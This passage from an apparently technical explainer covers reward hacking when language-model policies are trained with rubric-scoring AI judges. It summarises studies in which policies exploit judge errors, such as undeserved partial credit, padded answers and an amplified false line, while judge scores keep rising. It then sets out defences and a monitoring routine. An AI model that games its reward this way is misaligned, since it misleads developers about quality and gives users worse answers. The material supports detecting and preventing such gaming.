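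Training rewards the quirk from the first step. If the policy writes 2,000 answers per step, about two end in the false line, and they score above answers that are otherwise just as good. With a KL penalty $\beta$ of 0.1, a bonus of 1.0 multiplies the odds of such answers by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. According to the formula for the best policy, the trained policy uses the line 96% of the time. The judge would still pass the old audit, but it now overrates almost everything the policy writes.

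### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human verdicts throughout many training runs would have cost too much, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then trained policies on the proxies' scores and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards as each policy moved away from its starting point.

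The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{gold}}=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Roughly, $a$ measures how much real improvement the proxy offers, and $b$ measures how quickly its errors reduce that improvement. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the gold reward is 1.0 at $d=1$ and peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7, but nothing in the proxy reward marks this peak. The gold reward then falls to 0.98 at $d=5$ and to zero at $d=7.4$, where the policy is no better than before training.

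The peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, so a better judge moves it further out. Lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it to $d=4.5$ and raises the best gold reward to 1.79. Larger proxies and more labels had this kind of effect in the experiments, but the gold reward still fell eventually. These models are old and small, and the gold reward model isn't a person, so the shape of the curve is more useful today than its coefficients.

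### Gaming a rubric

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same divergence in training on rubrics. They found that a rubric can leave out important faults (covered in the section on written criteria), and also studied what happens when the judge applies the rubric badly.

They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policies on medical questions and on science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B for each subject. Three frontier models from different companies then graded answers from each stage on the same criteria. These three models weren't used in training, so a gap between their score and the judge's suggests that the judge made mistakes.

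Before training, the two judges looked fairly similar. On a separate set of answers marked by medical experts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9.

The difference grew during training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria the judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science, with no upward trend. The rise was nearly the same in weak-judge runs on medical questions with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. A rising share doesn't necessarily mean the judge is making more mistakes, since the share also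 rises as real improvements become rarer.

The table gives the panel's score for the policy trained on the weak judge's reward, and scores on HealthBench, which used different prompts and criteria and a different grader.

| Training step | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge | Panel's score, weak judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% | 24.6% |
| 50 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 29.9% |
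| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% | 33.2% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% | 36.5% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% | 37.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% | 36.0% |

The weak judge's policy peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The judge's own score was still rising near the end, so it did not reveal the decline. The policy still finished well above where it started on both measures, so this is a mild version of the curve above. The rows come from one training run per judge.

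The judges' most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to give credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. For example, a judge might credit an answer to the painkiller question that gives the maximum dose of one drug when the criterion requires both. Judges also credited statements that an answer only implied, or accepted any text on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same.

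The damage looks worse when the graders don't see the rubric. When frontier models rated overall quality from 1 to 7 without it, the medical policy trained with the weak judge scored 2.26 points below its starting model, and the one trained with the strong judge scored 0.95 points below. On science questions, the drops were 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

### When a cheap judge is good enough

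In September 2026, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and also trained the largest on law and finance questions with expert-written criteria. They used 12 judges, though not every run finished. Three frontier models scored the policies and provided the reference verdicts for checking each judge.

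The table shows eight of the judges. "Agreement" is how often each judge matched the reference verdicts on HealthBench criteria, and the other columns give the trained policies' scores on a mixture of hard and easier questions.

| Training judge | Agreement | HealthBench, 8B policy | HealthBench, 1.7B policy | Finance, 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 42% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84% | 37% | 26% | 45% |
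| GPT-OSS-120B | 83% | 43% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 45% | 32% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 46% | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 11% | 11% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 67% | 39% | 25% | 45% |
| LFM2 24B | 49% | 34% | 3% | 34% |
| No training | – | 33% | 29% | 23% |

Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, did almost as well as Grok 4.20, one of the expensive candidates. Averaged over the three subjects, Gemma came within about one point of the best judge, though Plesner and colleagues picked it after seeing the results. On finance, a judge's agreement with the reference verdicts did little to predict how well the policy it trained would score. GPT-OSS-120B matched 90% of the verdicts and Qwen3 Next 80B matched 81%, but the policy trained by GPT-OSS-120B scored seven points lower than the one trained by Qwen3 Next 80B.

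The paper's subtitle describes training as "robust to erroneous rewards", which overstates the results. With seven of the 11 judges tried, the smallest policy scored lower on the HealthBench mixture after training than before, although with nine of the 11 it improved on the hard questions alone. The baselines are also noisy, since the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 38%, five points above the untrained 8-billion-parameter one.

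The Qwen3 8B judge is the most worrying case. It had 76% agreement with the references and correctly credited 89% of the criteria that an answer met, compared with 77% and 92% for the larger Qwen3 235B judge. Yet the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 42% after training with the larger judge and only 11% after training with the smaller one. The researchers couldn't find the cause of this gap, and a developer who audited both judges would have had no reason to expect it.

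Scoring 1,000 HealthBench answers cost $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B. Opus received one criterion per call and Gemma up to three, but most of the difference comes from the price per token. At those rates, scoring the 96,000 answers in one training run costs about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. However, nobody trained a policy with Opus as the judge, so we don't know what policy it would have produced.

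### Do the two results conflict?

The experiments differ in several ways that matter:

| | Mahmoud and colleagues | Plesner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 12,519 medical, 19,806 science | 3,600 medical, 225 legal, 269 finance |
| Criteria | From an automated pipeline, none negative | By experts, some negative |
| Policies | 7 to 32 billion parameters | 1.7 to 8 billion parameters |
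| Judges used in training | 2 | 12 |
| Length of training | About 475 steps | About 100 steps, or 50 for law and finance |
| Answers scored in a medical run | About 1 million | About 96,000 |
| KL penalty | 0.01 | None |
| Quality ratings without the rubric | Yes | No |

Training length probably explains most of the apparent disagreement. The HealthBench runs with cheap judges ended at step 100. In the longer study, the weak and strong judges showed no difference at step 50 and were only 1.1 points apart at step 100. The decline in that study began after step 200, and its runs also scored more answers per step.

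The word "cheap" also covers very different judges. GPT-OSS-120B is the strong judge in the longer study and one of the inexpensive candidates in the other. Neither study suggests that a developer has to pay for a frontier judge, and both found that a bad enough judge does harm.

Error type is harder to compare, because neither experiment controlled it. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were mostly undeserved credit, which a policy can learn to exploit. Plesner and colleagues did not analyse which mistakes their judges made. In earlier work on code, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye flipped up to 20% of test results at random, and the final score stayed within about a point of the score from training on clean results. That fits the earlier distinction between random and systematic errors, because a policy can't learn to exploit random ones.

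A rise in rubric scores also doesn't rule out the harm that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they hid the rubric, and the shorter study shows signs of it. On law and finance, answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end, the limit cut off 35% to 96% of them, depending on the run. Plesner and colleagues say they didn't test for reward hacking and can't tell whether the extra text was useful.

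The measurements are therefore compatible, although the papers' titles conflict. A decent, cheap judge seems fine for a short run that the developer evaluates with the same kind of rubric. The only evidence about runs five times as long, or about whether answers are better overall, comes from the longer study, and it is discouraging. Training with Gemma 4 26B for 500 steps and having people compare the answers without a rubric would settle the matter.

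### Holding the policy back

The KL penalty is the oldest defence. In the 2022 experiments, a larger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance from it, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings, and the newer studies don't settle the question because neither tested more than one penalty. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's judgements gamed its judge despite a penalty of 0.01.

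In the weak judge's medical run, stopping at step 200 instead of step 450 would have avoided a modest loss of 1.5 points on HealthBench. But it is hard to know when to stop without paying for a frontier panel to check every stage.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric $C$ into the policy's prompt, have it write answers with the criteria in view, and then calculate how likely the policy would have been to write the same text without them:

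$$\Delta=\text{average per token of}\;\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, a gap of −0.4. If training raises the second figure to −0.6, the gap narrows to −0.1, so the policy has come closer to writing such answers without the rubric. The answers written with the rubric are a good target because even the untrained model scored 75% with the panel when it could see the medical criteria, whereas training with the weak judge never raised its score above 38% without them.

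The gap followed the panel's score closely, with a correlation of at least 0.91 within every run, and was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. However, in three weak-judge medical runs with policies of different sizes, choosing the step with the highest training reward instead of the one the panel scored highest lowered the panel's score by only 0.45% to 1.81%.

The signal can also miss flaws in the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though frontier models that couldn't see the rubric came to prefer the starting model. If the rubric omits something important, learning to meet its criteria can make the model's responses worse.

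### Letting judges disagree

A policy that exploits one judge's quirk may not get a high score from another. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, October 2026) used this idea in the reward. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and each judge read the whole rubric and rated an answer from 1 to 5.

Averaging two judges' ratings worked less well than using the better judge alone. Policies trained on ratings from only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or only DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 29.6% and 33.8% on HealthBench, respectively, while a policy trained on the average scored 30.7%. Liu and colleagues therefore give more weight to high-confidence ratings and ignore an answer's score when the judges' ratings differ widely.

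If judge $j$ spreads its probability over several ratings, let $E_j$ be the average rating and $\text{Var}_j$ its variance. The reward is

$$r=\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_jE_j}{\sum_j c_j},\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{1+\text{Var}_j}$$

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4 for answer A to the painkiller question, while the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The second judge's average is 3 and its variance is 1, so it gets half the weight of the first. The combined rating is 3.67, compared with 3.5 if both judges had equal weight.

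Suppose one judge is certain that answer B deserves a 5, while the other notices the false claim about the stomach and gives the answer a 2. On medical questions, the method ignores any answer on which the ratings differ by more than 1.2 points. It replaces B's reward with the average of the rest of its group, so B has an advantage of zero in GRPO. The false claim is no longer rewarded, but it isn't penalised either, even though one judge was right about it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can discard a correct warning.

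The table shows the effect of each change on HealthBench.

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% |
| Best single judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 33.9% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average | 30.7% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average, disagreements ignored | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disagreements ignored | 36.4% |

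The full method beat the best single judge by 2.5 points. GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, which favours policies trained on its judgements, but the full method still ranked first when a model from another company regraded the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers, the full method scored 41.2% against 40.6%, a difference that was not significant over five training runs.

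The HealthBench gain may also be partly due to luck. In a smaller test with Gemini and DeepSeek, the score was 31.4% when training used every answer and 33.0% when it ignored the 5% of answers with the strongest disagreement. But ignoring only 2% gave 27.3%, and ignoring 9% gave 30.1%. There is no obvious reason why ignoring 2% should do more harm than ignoring 9%. More likely, separate training runs differ by several points. The reported confidence intervals don't include this variation because they cover only the choice of test questions.

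A panel also can't catch a mistake that its judges share, and favouring long answers seems to be one. Before training, 4% of the policy's answers reached the smaller test's cut-off of 4,000 characters. After training with a single judge, the share was 16% for Gemini, 43% for GPT-4o-mini, 76% for DeepSeek and 97% for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding a length penalty to GPT-4o-mini's reward cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score rose from 29.6% to 31.4%. However, the cut-off itself favours short answers, and nobody checked whether these answers had become overconfident, as happened with a heavy length penalty in an earlier section.

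### Making each criterion harder to fool

A developer can also give the policy less to exploit by having the judge make fewer decisions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. If a program can check a criterion, the language model only copies the relevant value from the answer, and the program compares it with the correct value. The model judges only the remaining criteria.

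For the painkiller question, a criterion might require the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult. The model copies "4 g" from the answer, and the program compares it with the stored figure. The model isn't given the stored figure, because it might fill it in for an answer that never gave a dose. It isn't given the image either, because it could work out the solution from the image and credit the answer with it. The line about the stomach would still need a judge, because no program can recognise every way of wording it.

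Yu and colleagues tested these precautions on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 bad, adversarial ones. The figures for bad answers are the share of criteria that wrongly received credit.

| Type of answer | Full method | Correct value visible | No checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, accuracy | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| Reasoning without a final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
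| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

The three versions look the same on ordinary answers, so a normal audit would not have shown that the precautions matter. In these tests, the precautions removed between a seventh and a quarter of the undeserved credit, which is useful but leaves most of it for a policy to exploit.

Training the judge made a much larger difference on ordinary answers. The untrained judge handled 71.7% of criteria correctly, including choosing how to check each one. Reinforcement learning on verdicts that several frontier models had voted on raised this to 95.0%, and training the judge to imitate those verdicts instead raised it to 94.3%.

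The reward is also stricter than Liu and Wang's hard rules, because an answer that fails a single essential criterion gets zero.

Policies trained this way averaged 77.7%, 78.1% and 78.2% on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. Policies rewarded only for a correct final answer averaged 76.4%, 76.4% and 77.4%, and many of their benchmark scores levelled off or fell sooner. The main comparison includes no policy trained on an ordinary rubric reward without these precautions, so the gain could come from having more criteria rather than from making them harder to exploit. The researchers also used the reported benchmarks to choose each policy's best stage of training.

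### Fresh labels on current answers

None of these defences shows the developer what the policy has started to exploit. The simplest way to find out is to have people label the policy's current answers. They won't need to read many, because training makes the judge's worst mistakes common. In the example at the start of this section, one answer in 1,000 ended with the false line about a pharmacist, so a developer would have had to read about 1,000 answers to find one. After training, nearly every answer ends that way, and reading ten would be enough.

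The new labels can be used to correct the judge or train its replacement. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the policy's own answers ranks the policy's answers more accurately than one trained on a standard dataset. The policy generated those answers before preference training, so the result doesn't show how often to renew the labels. The equivalent for a rubric is to add a criterion that penalises whatever has gone wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics during training but did not test this.

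A judge retrained only on labels for the newest answers may stop giving low scores to earlier bad answers, and the policy can then return to them. Mixing the old labels with the new ones avoids this and has little downside.

### A monitoring routine

Before training, the developer holds out about 300 prompts. Every 25 or 50 training steps, the policy answers all of them and a second judge scores the answers. This judge should come from another model family, because related models tend to share mistakes, and its scores must never be used in the reward. An expensive judge is practical here because it scores so few answers. At the HealthBench price for Claude Opus 4.6, checking 300 answers at each of 20 stages would cost about $800, while scoring a million training answers would cost $133,000.

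People should compare answers less often, perhaps every 100 steps. They see a question and two answers in random order, one from the current policy and one from an earlier stage. They aren't told which is which and don't see the rubric. Hiding the rubric matters because the same frontier models reversed their preference when they could no longer see it. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, so a win rate below 43% is good evidence that the policy has got worse. At 67 cents a label, this costs $134, although medical answers need better-paid labellers with more time.

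At every check, a program should record the average answer length, the share of answers that hit the length limit, and the number of headings, bullet points and stock phrases per answer. This takes almost no compute. A developer should also read a few dozen answers each time, because the program counts only what someone thought of in advance.

Some patterns call for a halt:

| What the checks show | Likely cause | What to do |
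|---|---|---|
| The training reward rises, but the second judge's score is flat or falling for three checks in a row | The policy is exploiting the training judge | Go back to the second judge's best stage, then correct or replace the training judge |
| Both judges' scores rise, but people prefer the earlier answers | The criteria leave something out, or both judges share a bias | Rewrite the criteria using the labellers' reasons |
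| Length climbs steadily and many answers hit the limit | Padding earns reward | Compare answers of similar length, and try a mild penalty |
| Length collapses | The run has failed | Stop at once and inspect the judge's raw verdicts |

The last pattern can develop quickly. When Plesner and colleagues trained their smallest policy with LFM2 24B, the policy's average HealthBench answer shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token at step 49. A developer who checked only at the end would have run another 50 steps of training on almost empty answers.

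Three checks in a row is an untested rule of thumb. A single bad check on 300 prompts may be noise, and waiting for more does little harm when the decline is as slow as it was in the medical runs. The developer shouldn't keep the stage with the highest training reward, because in all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, that stage came within 25 steps of the end, whether or not the policy had already passed its best.
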